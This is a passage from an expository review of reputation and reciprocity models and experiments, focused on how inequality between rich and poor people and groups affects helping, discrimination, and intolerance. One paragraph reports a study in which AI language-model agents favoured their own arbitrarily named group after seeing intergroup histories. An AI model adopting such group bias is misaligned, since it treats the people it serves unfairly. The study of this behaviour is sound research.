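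The strong in Jones's model keep helping the weak even when nobody's ability ever changes, because the strong can profit from each other. When two strong people each give up 1 to provide the other with 2, both come out ahead, and a strong person who neglects the weak risks losing that gain. In the economists' model, contributing only moves income from one person to another. The rich gain nothing by exchanging income among themselves, so the group has nothing to withhold from a person who will always be rich. Kinship doesn't explain this difference between the models, since Jones's norms are also stable among selfish strangers.

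In this model, Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado find that the effect of greater inequality depends on the norm. Inequality makes a norm easier to sustain if it takes a smaller share of income from the rich than from the poor. If the norm takes a larger share from the rich, rising inequality can make them more likely to abandon it, especially when people seldom move between rich and poor. The norm that requires the least patience becomes more demanding of the rich as inequality rises to a critical level, and less demanding beyond it.

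## How often each party gives and needs help

A person who will always be rich has no reason to contribute to a pool of help that he will never draw on. He has no reason because he so seldom needs help, which is separate from how much he can give. A wealthy invalid may need her neighbours' help every week, while a healthy labourer with little to spare may need none for years.

To isolate this difference, suppose that everyone can give a benefit b at a cost c, but that some people get more requests than others and some need help more often. Take a woman who gets d requests a year from people in good standing and needs help q times a year (q no longer stands for the chance of knowing a score). In a long game her r is q/d, so reputation gives her a reason to help only if

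b × q/d > c.

With b = 4 and c = 1, she must need help more than once for every four requests she receives. Each act of help has one giver and one receiver, so on average people need help as often as they are asked for it. This is well above the threshold, and only people far from the average fail to meet it.

No published model of reputation seems to let members of a mixed population differ in these rates. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, for example, draws pairs uniformly at random and gives everyone the same chance of seeing a partner's reputation. Abell and Reyniers (2000), in *Generalised reciprocity and reputation in the theory of cooperation*, let people differ in "neediness", the probability of needing help, and derive limits on how much they can differ if everyone is to keep helping. But their games have only two or three players, as Axelrod (2000) explains in *On Six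 Advances in Cooperation Theory*.

The same ratio appears in the two-partner model in *Social Support among Heterogeneous Partners* (Vogt and Weesie, 2004). For both to keep helping, each partner's own need times b must exceed the other's need times c, since each gives when the other needs help. In this model, a single refusal ends all help between the partners. This is a much harsher penalty than losing standing until the next request, but the limit is the same. Someone who refuses every request saves d × c a year and loses q × b. If the saving is larger, she does better by dropping out, however long others withhold help, and only a further penalty could keep her in.

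### The rich agent who seldom needs anyone

A self-sufficient person who gets five requests for each time she needs help has a ratio of needs to requests of 0.2. She refuses because refusing saves her 1 and loses her 0.8.

If her wealth lowers her cost of helping below 0.8, the same ratio is enough to make helping worthwhile for her again. Vogt and Weesie call this compensation. In their basic example, the benefit b is three times the cost c for both partners, and exactly one of them needs help in each round. If they need it equally often, mutual help requires at least a 50% chance of another round. If one of them needs it in only a third of rounds, the requirement rises to 75%, because that partner has less to lose if the help stops.

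If the ratio of benefit to cost is 4 for one partner and 2 for the other, the requirement is 67% when both need help equally often. It falls to 60% if the partner with the higher ratio needs help in a third of rounds. If she needs it in two-thirds, the other partner has no reason to help even if the relationship never ends. Unequal means can therefore offset the effect of unequal needs or make it worse. It is uncertain whether wealth raises or lowers an agent's ratio, since it may reduce both what she gains from help and what she gives up by providing it.

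Whom people ask for help also matters. Suppose half of a group is rich and half is poor, a rich person needs help once a year and a poor person four times, and b = 4 and c = 1 for everyone. The table shows what each would earn if nobody refused.

| Whom people ask | Requests per rich person | Rich person's need per request | Rich person's net gain per year | Poor person's net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
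| Anyone | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| Only the rich | 5 | 0.2 | −1 | 16 |
| Only their own group | 1 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

When people ask anyone for help, the rich have enough at stake to keep giving it. But if people spare the poor and ask only the rich, they overload the rich, on whom the poor depend. The rich then do better by withdrawing, so the 16 in the table does not occur.

The rich gain most if each group keeps to itself. The poor then lose fairly little, 1.5 a year, as long as they can help each other. If they have nothing to give, they get no help. An exclusive norm, which excuses the rich for refusing the poor, has the same effect on the ratio as separation, because requests that the rich may freely refuse don't count towards d. A rich agent who would leave an inclusive system may therefore stay in an exclusive one.

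### The poor one who often needs help

When everyone gave and needed help equally often, r could never exceed 1. For a person who needs help five times for every request she receives, r is 5 in a long game. If she refused a request, she would lose help worth 20, so she has a reason to meet it even if she gives up 19 to do so.

She would give up more to help than the 4 that the recipient gains, so the group as a whole would be better off if she refused. If she can help at all, though, she will do so very reliably. Concern for standing most strongly motivates the people least able to give, and has the least influence on those who could give most easily.

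Receiving help does not use up a person's standing, as it would use up money or tokens. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) examines a system in which people obtain a shared resource with tokens called karma. Agents who urgently needed the resource more often than others did not get more of it, and the system gave them an incentive to save their karma for their most urgent moments. Giving them more would require changing the system, such as by handing out karma unequally. When help depends on standing, someone who needs help twice as often gets it twice as often, provided she meets the requests that come to her.

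### The person whom nobody asks

Some people are never asked for help, perhaps because everybody assumes that they have nothing to give. For them d is zero, and the condition never applies because they never have to choose whether to help. Under Sugden's rule they start in good standing, and observers revise a person's standing only after that person's turn as donor. They therefore stay in good standing for life, and every able donor has a reason to help them.

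A poor person whom others ask for help loses his good standing the first time he refuses a recipient in good standing. Able donors then help him seldom or never, depending on the norm. An equally poor person whom nobody asks keeps his good standing, though neither has ever given anything. Not asking the poor therefore excuses them without anyone having to verify that they can't give, but it sends more requests to the rich.

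Judging only refusals also gives people who can help a reason to avoid being asked. A person who stays out of reach when others might ask saves c each time and has no refusals on record. To prevent this, observers would have to judge absences too.

All of this depends on the label people start with. If newcomers began in bad standing, a person nobody asks for help could never improve hers. Under image scoring, her score stays at zero, so donors always help her if their threshold is 0 but never if it is 1. In the travellers' community, people with no record of service did worse, which suggests that an empty record doesn't count as good in practice.

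There is a theoretical case for helping people whose reputation is unknown. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, add a third label, "unknown", to good and bad. They find that under any stable norm with full cooperation, people help both good and unknown recipients, and they compare this to the presumption of innocence. In their model, however, anyone may be unknown at times, so refusing unknown recipients would reduce help for everybody. If the same few people were always unknown, refusing them would hurt those few, and everyone else would lose little.

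### Short games and slow lives

In a game that may end, the pace of requests and needs matters as well as their ratio. Let q and d now be the chances per round of needing help and of getting a request, and let the game last m rounds on average. The counting argument that gave r for equal people then gives

r = q / [d + 1/(m − 1)].

The extra term has the same effect as additional requests. With m = 500, a person who gets a request in 3% of rounds and needs help in 1% has an r of 0.31. If b = 4, she loses 1.25 by refusing, so she has a reason to help. Someone who gets requests and needs help a tenth as often has the same ratio of needs to requests, but his r is only 0.20. He refuses because he loses only 0.80 by doing so, as the game is likely to end before a bad reputation does him much harm.

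Impatience works the same way. Vogt and Weesie multiply the chance of another round, which partners share, by the weight each partner gives that round, which can differ. A person who values each round 0.2% less than the one before treats a game of 500 rounds as if it had about 250. In the group of 100 people with equal rates, this lowers r from 0.83 to 0.71. A rich agent who seldom deals with others has to be especially patient, because the help she might lose is far in the future.

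### When nobody is watching

Kim and Murase show that, in a long game, people have no less reason to help when observers miss most of what they do. Suppose that observers see only one act in ten and otherwise leave the donor's reputation unchanged. A refusal is then ten times less likely to damage that reputation, but the damage lasts ten times longer because observers also miss nine out of ten of the donor's attempts to repair it. The two effects cancel, so the condition remains b × q/d > c.

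The same reasoning applies to each person separately, so a recluse whom observers seldom see has as much reason to help as a celebrity, if both have long enough to live with the consequences. In a finite game the cancellation is incomplete. If observers see a fraction f of a person's acts, the expected loss from refusing is b times

q / {d + 1/[f(m − 1)]}.

Letting observers see only one act in ten therefore has the same effect as making the game about a tenth as long. In the group of 100 with 500 rounds, b must be three times c, compared with 1.2 times when observers see every act. Kim and Murase add that the cancellation fails when people form their opinions privately, because seeing fewer acts makes them disagree more.

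In a long game, the incentive to help weakens when some of a person's acts are more visible than others. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models a mix of public acts, which observers always see, and private ones, which they see only sometimes. Helping in private is worthwhile if b/c exceeds the average chance that observers see an act divided by the chance that they see a private one. If half of all acts are public and observers see 10% of the private ones, the average is 55%, and b must be more than 5.5 times c. A person who refuses in private will probably not be seen, and if they are, they can soon repair their reputation in public. If every act were private, b would only have to exceed c.

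This could be bad for the weak if help to them attracts less notice than help to the strong. Suppose half of all recipients are weak, and observers see 10% of what donors do for the weak but everything they do for the strong. If b = 4, a donor who needs help as often as they are asked for it loses 7.3 by refusing a strong recipient but 0.73 by refusing a weak one, which is less than the 1 saved by refusing. Donors could therefore have an incentive to help only the strong, even if the norm treats both refusals as equally bad.

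Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, considered a different problem from forgetting, in which donors and observers may not know a recipient's reputation. In the version that Kim and Murase analyse, people help a recipient whose reputation they don't know, so a bad reputation harms its holder only when the donor knows it. The expected loss is therefore proportional to how often donors know the reputation. If they know it half of the time, helping is worthwhile for a person with b = 4 and c = 1 only if that person needs help more than once for every two requests they receive.

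Kim and Murase find that punishment can make up for this, and it could also keep rich agents cooperating even though they seldom need help. In their example, a donor who meets a recipient in bad standing can give up 0.5 to make the recipient lose 4. An agent with a ratio of 0.2 would then lose 0.2 × (4 + 4), or 1.6, by refusing to help, instead of 0.8. But when people often fail to give help they meant to give, punishment can leave everyone worse off than if nobody helped at all, so it is dangerous in a population where many people cannot help.

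### Passing help on

In one model, people have very unequal numbers of occasions to give and receive help, but it concerns upstream reciprocity, another kind of indirect reciprocity in which a person who has received help then helps someone else. Iwagami and Masuda (2009), in *Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks*, simulated 10,000 players in a network where most had a few contacts and some, the hubs, had a great many. A player could start a chain by helping a randomly chosen contact, who could end the chain or help a contact of their own.

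Generous players always started a chain and passed help on 80% of the time, while defectors did neither. Chains reached players roughly in proportion to their number of contacts, so hubs received and passed on far more help than others. When a generous hub prospered, its neighbours copied it and it received still more help from them, whereas neighbours who copied a defecting hub stopped helping. Generosity spread from the hubs to the whole network when b was only 1.5 times c. When all players had eight contacts chosen at random, generosity failed even when b was ten times c.

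Defectors earned more on average than generous players throughout, but they became less common because players copied their most successful neighbour, who was usually a hub. A player with few contacts who copies a hub's generosity doesn't acquire the hub's income. Iwagami and Masuda expect that cooperation would decrease if players compared earnings per contact instead, and they call this a major limitation.

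The result can't replace a model of reputation with unequal rates. Donors who pass help on respond to what they have received and ignore what the next recipient has done, so a defector gets as much help as a generous player in the same position. This makes the system easy to exploit, but it also protects people who have nothing to give. They end the chain without getting a bad reputation, and later chains are as likely to reach them as before. Their difficulty is a lack of contacts, since people with few contacts get little help however willing they are to pass it on.

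## Unequal groups and the spread of discrimination

Rich and poor people often belong to groups that others can tell apart, for example by religion, language or skin colour. A donor can then refuse to help someone because of their group, whatever that person's own record. Martinez-Vaquero designed his 2023 model to find out when such discrimination spreads and whether inequality between the groups encourages it.

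### Poverty as help that fails

The model divides a very large population into groups A and B, with a share y of people in A. Pairs meet at random and play the donation game, everyone sees every act, and everyone follows the same leading eight norm. The model represents poverty as the probability that a lack of resources stops someone who intends to help. This probability is ε_A in group A and ε_B in group B. Its average over the whole population, ε, is the global economic stress.

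Martinez-Vaquero treats a group's income as proportional to the help its members can carry out. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when all incomes are equal, is then

G = y(1 − y)(ε_B − ε_A)/(1 − ε).

For example, if 70% of people are in group A and the rest are in group B, and members of A fail 15% of the time and members of B 65%, then ε is 0.3 and G is 0.15. Changing G while holding ε fixed changes inequality but not total wealth.

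Tolerant people ignore group membership and follow the norm. Intolerant people never help members of the other group and always consider them bad. They consider members of their own group bad for helping an outsider and good for refusing to. This goes further than the exclusive norm, because it also shuts out able outsiders and treats helping them as bad.

### When an intolerant newcomer gains

To test whether an attitude can spread, Martinez-Vaquero starts with a population in which each group is wholly tolerant or wholly intolerant and lets reputations settle. He then gives one group a few members with the opposite attitude. If they earn more on average than the rest of their group, their attitude can invade. The test covers only the start of an invasion, so it doesn't show whether the new attitude eventually takes over or coexists with the old one.

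With b/c = 2, he finds that intolerance cannot spread in many tolerant populations when the groups are equal, but it does spread as inequality grows, even though total wealth stays the same.

This can happen under Simple Standing, a group II norm. Suppose b = 2 and c = 1, 30% of people belong to a minority, and 55% of all intended help fails. Good standing then brings 0.45 × 2, or 0.9, before a person's next turn as donor. Refusing someone in good standing saves 1 and loses 0.9, so an intolerant person gains 0.1 each time. But she also wastes help on members of her own group who have failed to help an outsider in good standing, because she approves of them while everyone else considers them bad. She loses 1 each time she helps one of them and gains nothing, since she could have refused and kept her standing.

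If both groups are equally poor, an intolerant member of the minority refuses someone in good standing in 54% of her turns as donor and wastes help in 9%. These figures exclude attempts that would have failed anyway. She gains 0.054 per turn and loses 0.089, so intolerance dies out. If the minority is instead rich and fails only 10% of the time, while the majority fails 74%, overall stress is still 55% and the Gini coefficient is 0.3. Few members of the minority have failed an outsider in this case, so an intolerant member wastes help in only 1.4% of her turns. She gains 0.047 per turn and loses 0.014, so intolerance can spread.

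Martinez-Vaquero concludes that intolerance arises more easily in poor minorities, although he finds that a small rich minority can alternate between tolerance and intolerance. In this example, however, only the rich minority becomes intolerant. If a poor minority fails to help 90% of the time and the majority 40%, an intolerant member of the minority wastes so much help on her own group that she does worse than her tolerant neighbours.

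Like the model, the example also assumes that helping costs the rich as much as the poor. If it cost the rich minority 0.8 instead of 1, they would lose more by refusing an outsider than they would save, so they would stay tolerant.

### How poor the population has to be

*Spreading of intolerance under economic stress* (Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta, 2014) links intolerance to free-riding in an earlier model without inequality. Under the norms of groups I and II, people who never help anyone can invade, and intolerance can spread, once ε exceeds (b − c)/b. With b/c = 2, this requires more than half of all intended help to fail.

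The payoffs in the later model imply that inequality cannot lower this floor. Under group II norms, a person's good standing is worth (1 − ε)b whichever group she belongs to, because her future donors come from both groups. As long as this exceeds c, she loses by refusing any outsider in good standing. Her poverty doesn't matter, because a failed attempt has neither a cost nor a benefit for her. Under group I norms, good standing is worth at least as much relative to the cost of keeping it, because the people who reward it are richer than average.

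Martinez-Vaquero concludes that inequality can promote intolerance even more than overall stress does. But when b/c is 2, inequality can make a tolerant population vulnerable to intolerance only if at least half of its intended help already fails. When helping is less worthwhile, with b/c at 1.25, the minimum failure rate falls to 20%.

### Once one group has turned

When one group becomes intolerant, the other almost always follows, especially if the first group is the majority. This happens because a tolerant person can no longer gain anything from the intolerant group, which considers her bad whatever she does. Suppose the intolerant group makes up 70% of the population and 30% of help fails in both groups. With b = 2, a member of the tolerant minority can expect only 0.3 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.42 from good standing. She gives up 1 by helping, so she does better by refusing outsiders.

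By the same calculation, she also does better by refusing to help her own group. At this stage the model compares only tolerant and intolerant people, so it doesn't test whether a minority cut off in this way would stop helping altogether.

Under the norms of groups I and II, no change in wealth or its distribution restores tolerance once both groups are intolerant. A person who helps someone in the other group gets nothing in return from that group, and her own group judges her badly for it. Martinez-Vaquero told AIP Publishing, in *Fighting Intolerance with Physics* (2023), that once intolerance begins to act, it is "almost unstoppable in the presence of inequality".

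The norms of group III, Staying and Judging, are much more resistant to intolerance. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found that a tolerant population following either norm repels intolerance at every level of stress, and that tolerance can sometimes spread in the minority even when both groups are intolerant. This is because an unjustified refusal does lasting damage under these norms. A refusal by someone who can never help also does lasting damage, so these norms, which best protect a poor group from discrimination, are among the harshest towards its poorest members.

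### Redistribution as prevention

Redistribution in the model moves resources between the groups without changing overall stress. In the example of the rich minority, making the groups equal before anyone turns intolerant is enough to prevent the outbreak. Martinez-Vaquero finds a wide range of conditions in which early redistribution works but no later transfer reliably restores tolerance.

In a narrower range of conditions, redistribution can still work after the smaller group has become intolerant, but it may take two steps. The first shifts wealth towards the intolerant minority until its members again do better by being tolerant. The second equalises wealth between the groups to keep tolerance stable. A government that tried this would have to begin by rewarding the people who discriminate. If the population is poor enough, intolerance can invade however wealth is divided between the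 groups.

These results assume that redistribution uses up no resources, which Martinez-Vaquero describes as the best case. In the example, equal groups resist intolerance when 55% of help fails but not when 60% does. If the transfers used up enough resources to raise the overall failure rate from 55% to 60%, equality would no longer protect the population.

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta tried a different remedy, in which an outside body pays part or all of the cost of helping the other group. Subsidizing one group makes only that group tolerant, even when the subsidy covers the full cost. Subsidizing both can turn a fully intolerant population tolerant under some conditions, but intolerance returns when the payments stop unless the economy has improved by then.

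### When both people are in bad standing

When donor and recipient are both in bad standing, the donor regains good standing by helping under group I norms and by refusing under group II norms. Two such people rarely meet in a population of equals who seldom make mistakes, but they often meet in a poor group, where many people are in bad standing because observers judge failed help as refusal.

Martinez-Vaquero compares group I and group II norms in a population with a rich, intolerant majority of 70% and a poor, tolerant minority, with global stress at 0.3. When the Gini coefficient is also 0.3, members of the minority who follow a group II norm intend to help the rich, who shun them, about three times as often as they intend to help each other. Under a group I norm, they intend to help everyone.

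However, these values imply that ε_A is 0 and ε_B is 1, so the rich always succeed when they try to help and the poor never do. The threefold difference is therefore only in intentions, and the rich receive nothing from the poor. The table gives results from the model's equations for the group II norm L4 at this and two lower levels of inequality.

| Gini coefficient | Intended help the rich carry out | Intended help the poor carry out | How often the poor intend to help the rich | How often the poor intend to help each other |
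|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal groups) | 70% | 70% | 51% | 82% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 35% | 70% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 91% | 28% |

When the groups are equally wealthy, the minority prefers its own members because the majority keeps refusing people in good standing. As the minority gets poorer, more of its members fail to help and lose their good standing. The majority's refusals then look justified, even to the people it refuses. At a Gini coefficient of 0.15, the poor still favour the rich, but by much less than three to one, and they can act on about a third of their intentions.

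The pattern depends on observers treating inability as unwillingness. If the minority in the last row excused its own members for failing to help, they would all keep their good standing, and the majority's refusals would no longer look justified. Members of the minority would then always intend to help each other, but would intend to help the rich only 57% of the time.

Group I norms avoid the problem differently. A poor person in bad standing has a reason to help anyone, including a neighbour who is also in bad standing, so a failure doesn't lead to further refusals within the group. Martinez-Vaquero notes that, as a result, the group is less able to punish members who deserve their bad standing.

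How two people in bad standing treat each other may be less fixed than the leading eight suggest. In *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled populations where a newcomer with a different strategy sometimes judges a recipient by the population's average standing instead of the recipient's own. With b/c = 1.5 and error rates of 2%, eight more combinations of norm and strategy become stable and highly cooperative when newcomers do this only 10% of the time. These combinations use the same assessment rules as the leading eight but reverse what two people in bad standing do to each other. The same assessment rule could therefore go with either solidarity or mutual refusal among the poor. Wei and colleagues assume equal ability, so they don't show which would last in a poor group.

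People who often fail to help also do badly when they don't belong to a recognisable group. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, simulated 100 people with different error rates and private opinions of one another. Those who were more likely to do the opposite of what they intended earned less under six of the leading eight norms. The exceptions, Stern Judging and Judging, don't help the poor, because opinions become random under the first and everyone ends up with a bad reputation under the second.

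### Biased norms between equally able groups

No later reputation model appears to give two groups unequal means the way Martinez-Vaquero does. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) mentions differences in wealth only as a possible extension. But Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, examine a related problem, in which the whole population shares a biased norm. People use one rule to judge how others treat their own group and another to judge how they treat outsiders. The majority makes up 90% of the population, b/c is 5, and both groups are equally able.

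Smit and Santos checked all 65,536 combinations of a norm and a strategy for each group. The majority can sustain help among its own members even if the minority never helps anyone, but the minority can't do the same if the majority never helps, because it is too small. A member of the minority who can get help only from her own group can expect 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 from good standing, which is less than the cost of helping (c = 1). A member of the majority can expect 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Small groups therefore depend on large ones even when their members are just as able to help.

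Smit and Santos measure fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. The norms that combine high fairness with high cooperation all use Stern Judging or Simple Standing for encounters with insiders and with outsiders, but not necessarily the same rule for both. A norm can therefore treat insiders and outsiders differently and still leave the groups about equally well off. An unbiased norm can also be perfectly fair by this measure because nobody cooperates.

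A fair outcome may also be hard to reach even when it would be stable. Smit and Santos simulated 50 agents who learned by trial and error, with b/c raised to 10. Stern Judging and Simple Standing can each sustain help in 97% of encounters, but the learners helped in 65% under Stern Judging and 9% under Simple Standing.

In one variation, Smit and Santos made the majority more likely to fail. The number of stable combinations didn't change until the majority's failure rate passed 43%. They didn't test a minority that was more likely to fail, so this check doesn't cover the poor minority that matters most in Martinez-Vaquero's model.

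People may also adopt a bias by copying those around them, without first comparing payoffs. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested this with AI language models placed in two groups with arbitrary names. When giving points away left agents with fewer for themselves, the group name alone produced only about 2 points of favouritism out of 10. Seeing how the groups treated each other over ten rounds added 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of 15 OpenAI models. When Chen instead showed agents a history in which their own group favoured the other group, all 15 models favoured the other group too. Eleven also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group.

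Agents like these could abandon discrimination if they saw enough others do so, even where a lone tolerant agent would be worse off. This can't happen in Martinez-Vaquero's model, where tolerance can spread only if it benefits those who practise it when almost nobody else does.

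## Experiments in which givers differ in wealth

In the donation game a donor either helps or refuses, so observers never have to compare a rich person's large gift with a poor person's small one. If real observers reward the benefit a gift delivers, the rich can earn a good reputation while giving up little of their wealth, and the poor can barely earn one. If they reward the sacrifice instead, a poor person who gives half of their money can earn as good a reputation as a rich person who does the same. Several experiments provide evidence on which of the two observers reward by giving some participants more money than others before letting them share it.

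### Equal generosity, unequal gifts

In *Propagation of Economic Inequality Through Reciprocity and Reputation*, Hackel and Zaki (2018) found that people repay richer givers more than poorer ones who are equally generous. Some givers received 200 points in total and others 60, and all could repeatedly share either 20% or 50%. A separate group of recipients then repeatedly chose which giver to deal with. In each round they saw how many points the giver had available and how many were shared.

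Recipients then did a surprise task in which they could share points with the givers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Reciprocity Can Magnify Inequality*, recipients had the same number of points to divide with each giver, so they had no strategic reason to favour the rich. They returned a larger percentage to givers who usually shared half. But they also returned more to givers who had more, and the rich ended up further ahead.

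In a second experiment, recipients rated the givers from one to five stars instead of repaying them, supposedly to help future investors decide whom to trust. Among givers who never shared 50%, the rich averaged 0.8 stars more than the poor. Investors chose the top-rated giver 93% of the time, so a modestly higher rating could lead to a much higher income.

In their introduction, which Bownds (2018) quotes in a blog post, Hackel and Zaki suggest that this happens because people come to like whoever is around when they receive a reward, even if its size reflects the giver's wealth rather than generosity. In their reinforcement learning model, a person keeps an estimate of each partner's value and moves it part of the way towards the latest result after every encounter. The result can be the points received or the share given. Participants who put more weight on points also favoured the rich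 more strongly.

Someone can reward generosity and still favour the rich. Suppose a giver's score combines total points received, divided by 100, with the share given, divided by 50%, so that both measures run from 0 to 1. If the weights are m on points and 1 − m on share, a rich giver who shares half scores 1, a poor giver who shares half scores 1 − 0.7m, and a rich giver who shares a fifth scores 0.4. With m at 0.3, the scores are 1, 0.79 and 0.4. The rich giver who shares a fifth scores higher than the poor giver only if m exceeds 0.86, even though he gives 40 points and she gives 30.

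### What observers can see

Outside the laboratory, people often see a gift without knowing what the giver could afford. In *Invisible Inequality Leads to Punishing the Poor and Rewarding the Rich*, Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2019) asked 315 Americans which of five donors to charity should get a $1 bonus. The donations matched national averages, from $1,874 for incomes under $25,000 to $4,130 for incomes between $100,000 and $200,000. The poorest donor had therefore given at least 7.5% of their income and the richest at most 4.1%. Participants who saw only the donations tended to reward the richest donor, and those who also saw the incomes tended to reward the poorest.

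The next experiment let people punish as well as reward. The five members of each group received incomes of 55, 19, 13, 9 and 4 units per round for ten rounds, roughly the distribution of income in the United States. Each player chose how much to pay into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Players then saw everyone's contributions. Depending on the condition, they could spend a unit to raise or lower another player's payoff by 3 units.

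On average, the richest players contributed 20.5 of their 55 units, or 37%, and the poorest 2.8 of their 4, or 71%. The overview *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* reports that the rich commonly give a smaller share in such games. When players could not see each other's incomes, they rewarded the rich and punished the poor. The poorest player could give everything and still look stingier than a rich player who gave 8%. When incomes were visible, players rewarded the poor and punished the rich.

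Visible incomes also led to larger contributions overall. When incomes were hidden, the richest players gave less and less over the ten rounds. The Gini coefficient was about 0.45 for the incomes, and by the end of the game it averaged 0.24 in groups with hidden incomes and 0.17 in groups with visible ones. The pattern of rewards and punishments was the same in a third experiment, with 440 people, where players earned their income rank by doing a task well. In a fourth, participants who saw only how much five New York school districts had raised for their schools chose to tax mostly the poorer districts, while those who also saw the districts' incomes chose to tax the richer ones.

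Hackel and Zaki's recipients could see how much each giver had, yet they still favoured the rich. This result is compatible with that of the public goods game if people care about both the amount given and the share of the giver's money it represents, but care more about the share when they can see it. Hackel and Zaki compared rich and poor givers who gave the same share, so their gifts differed only in amount. In the public goods game, the rich gave larger amounts but a smaller share, and the smaller share outweighed the larger amounts.

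*Donors’ Social Class and Their Prosocial Reputation* also suggests that people consider whether a donor is sincere. Across its four studies, people thought lower-class donors cared more genuinely about others than upper-class donors did, and gave the lower-class donors better reputations. When donors gave the same percentage of their income, drawing attention to what the money achieved made the upper-class donors seem more sincere.

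However, in Nishi, Shirado and colleagues' *Inequality and Visibility of Wealth in Experimental Social Networks* (2015), making wealth visible reduced cooperation, the number of connections between people and their overall wealth. High initial inequality alone did little harm. Seeing incomes may have had the opposite effect in the public goods game because players could aim rewards and punishments at individuals.

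### A rich partner or a fair one

When people choose a future partner, preferring the rich may be sensible. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, made people choose between wealth and fairness. They gave 298 people either $2.50 or $0.50, and each had to send 50% ("fair") or 20% ("stingy") of it to someone else. Another 489 people each saw two of these decisions and picked which giver they wanted to receive money from in a second game. The choosers knew there was a 10% or a 50% chance that the givers' wealth would change, making the rich poor and the poor rich.

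A stingy rich giver sends $0.50, twice as much as a fair poor one. The table shows what people chose and the average payoff from each choice, assuming that givers keep sending the same share.

| Rich giver v. poor giver | Chance of a change | Payoff from rich giver | Payoff from poor giver | Chose rich | Chose poor | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fair | 10% | $1.15 | $0.35 | 79% | 9% | 13% |
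| Both fair | 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | 33% | 21% | 46% |
| Both stingy | 10% | $0.46 | $0.14 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| Both stingy | 50% | $0.30 | $0.30 | 29% | 24% | 47% |
| Stingy rich, fair poor | 10% | $0.46 | $0.35 | 37% | 49% | 13% |
| Stingy rich, fair poor | 50% | $0.30 | $0.75 | 12% | 74% | 14% |

When both givers were equally fair and wealth was stable, people overwhelmingly preferred the rich one. When the rich giver was stingy, about half preferred the poor one, although this lowered their average payoff by 11 cents. Among people with a preference, 57% chose the poor giver and 43% the rich one. That difference could be chance, but purely self-interested people would have clearly favored the rich giver. Raihani and Barclay suggest that some choosers wanted to punish the stingy giver, since they had not been told that rejected givers would play again anyway.

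Fairness also predicted later giving. Of the 298 givers, 268 sent the same share in both games, and the poor were about as likely to be fair as the rich. A fair poor partner becomes the more profitable choice once the chance of a change in wealth exceeds 18%.

### Whether reputation makes groups more unequal

Hackel and Zaki's results suggest that reputation widens existing gaps in wealth. Tsvetkova (2021), in *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games*, reanalysed nine experiments in which nobody started with an advantage. Groups of ten or more people repeatedly played cooperation games, with or without information about each other's past conduct.

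She measured inequality by the Gini coefficient of final payoffs and by how closely each person's payoff matched how often they had cooperated. When the experimenters matched partners at random, information about past conduct lowered the Gini coefficient in seven of eight comparisons. Reputation makes more people cooperate, and people who behave alike earn similar amounts.

When people chose their own partners, the Gini coefficient rose in 10 of 23 comparisons, so there was no consistent effect. But payoffs followed cooperation more closely in 12 of the 15 comparisons left after Tsvetkova excluded eight in which nearly everyone cooperated. With random matching, they did so in six of eight comparisons, too few to rule out chance.

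Tsvetkova's simulations suggest that reputation might increase inequality when people choose their partners and many of them never cooperate, because reputation lets the others isolate these defectors. She considers the defectors' loss from this isolation deserved, but only if they could have cooperated. A phenotypic defector would look exactly like the persistent defectors in her simulations and lose just as much. Her finding that reputation seldom widens inequality therefore applies to people with equal means, and doesn't contradict Hackel and Zaki.

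### When only the partner can repay

Under the standing rule, how much the recipient could give did not affect the donor's reason to help, because third parties provided the reward. It matters a lot in direct reciprocity, because a partner with little to give has little to withhold if the donor refuses to help. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) worked out how much inequality is possible before such cooperation breaks down.

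In their model, n people play a repeated public goods game. Each round, person i receives an endowment eᵢ and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The game multiplies her contribution by her productivity pᵢ, which lies between 1 and n, and divides the result equally among everyone, so she gets back pᵢ/n of each unit she contributes and loses the rest.

Suppose that everyone stops contributing for good as soon as anyone holds back. Someone who contributes nothing saves (1 − pᵢ/n)eᵢ in every round. From the next round on, she loses her share of what the others would have contributed. If δ is the chance of another round, everyone has a reason to contribute everything if, for each person who has an endowment,

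δ × (1/n) × (the sum of pⱼeⱼ over everyone else) ≥ (1 − pᵢ/n)eᵢ.

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues prove that if this harsh strategy cannot sustain full cooperation, no other strategy can. When two people both have a productivity of 1.6, full cooperation cannot be sustained at any δ if one has more than four times the other's endowment. If the richer person has a productivity of 1.9 and the poorer one 1.3, the limit rises to 13 times, because the richer person loses only 0.05 of each unit she contributes.

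The experiment tested the model on pairs of people in five treatments. The last two columns of the table follow from the condition and the payoffs.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Chance of another round needed | Gain if both contribute everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 25% | 60% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 75% | 60% |
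| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 37% | 60% |
| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 23% | 75% |
| Misaligned inequality | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | impossible | 45% |

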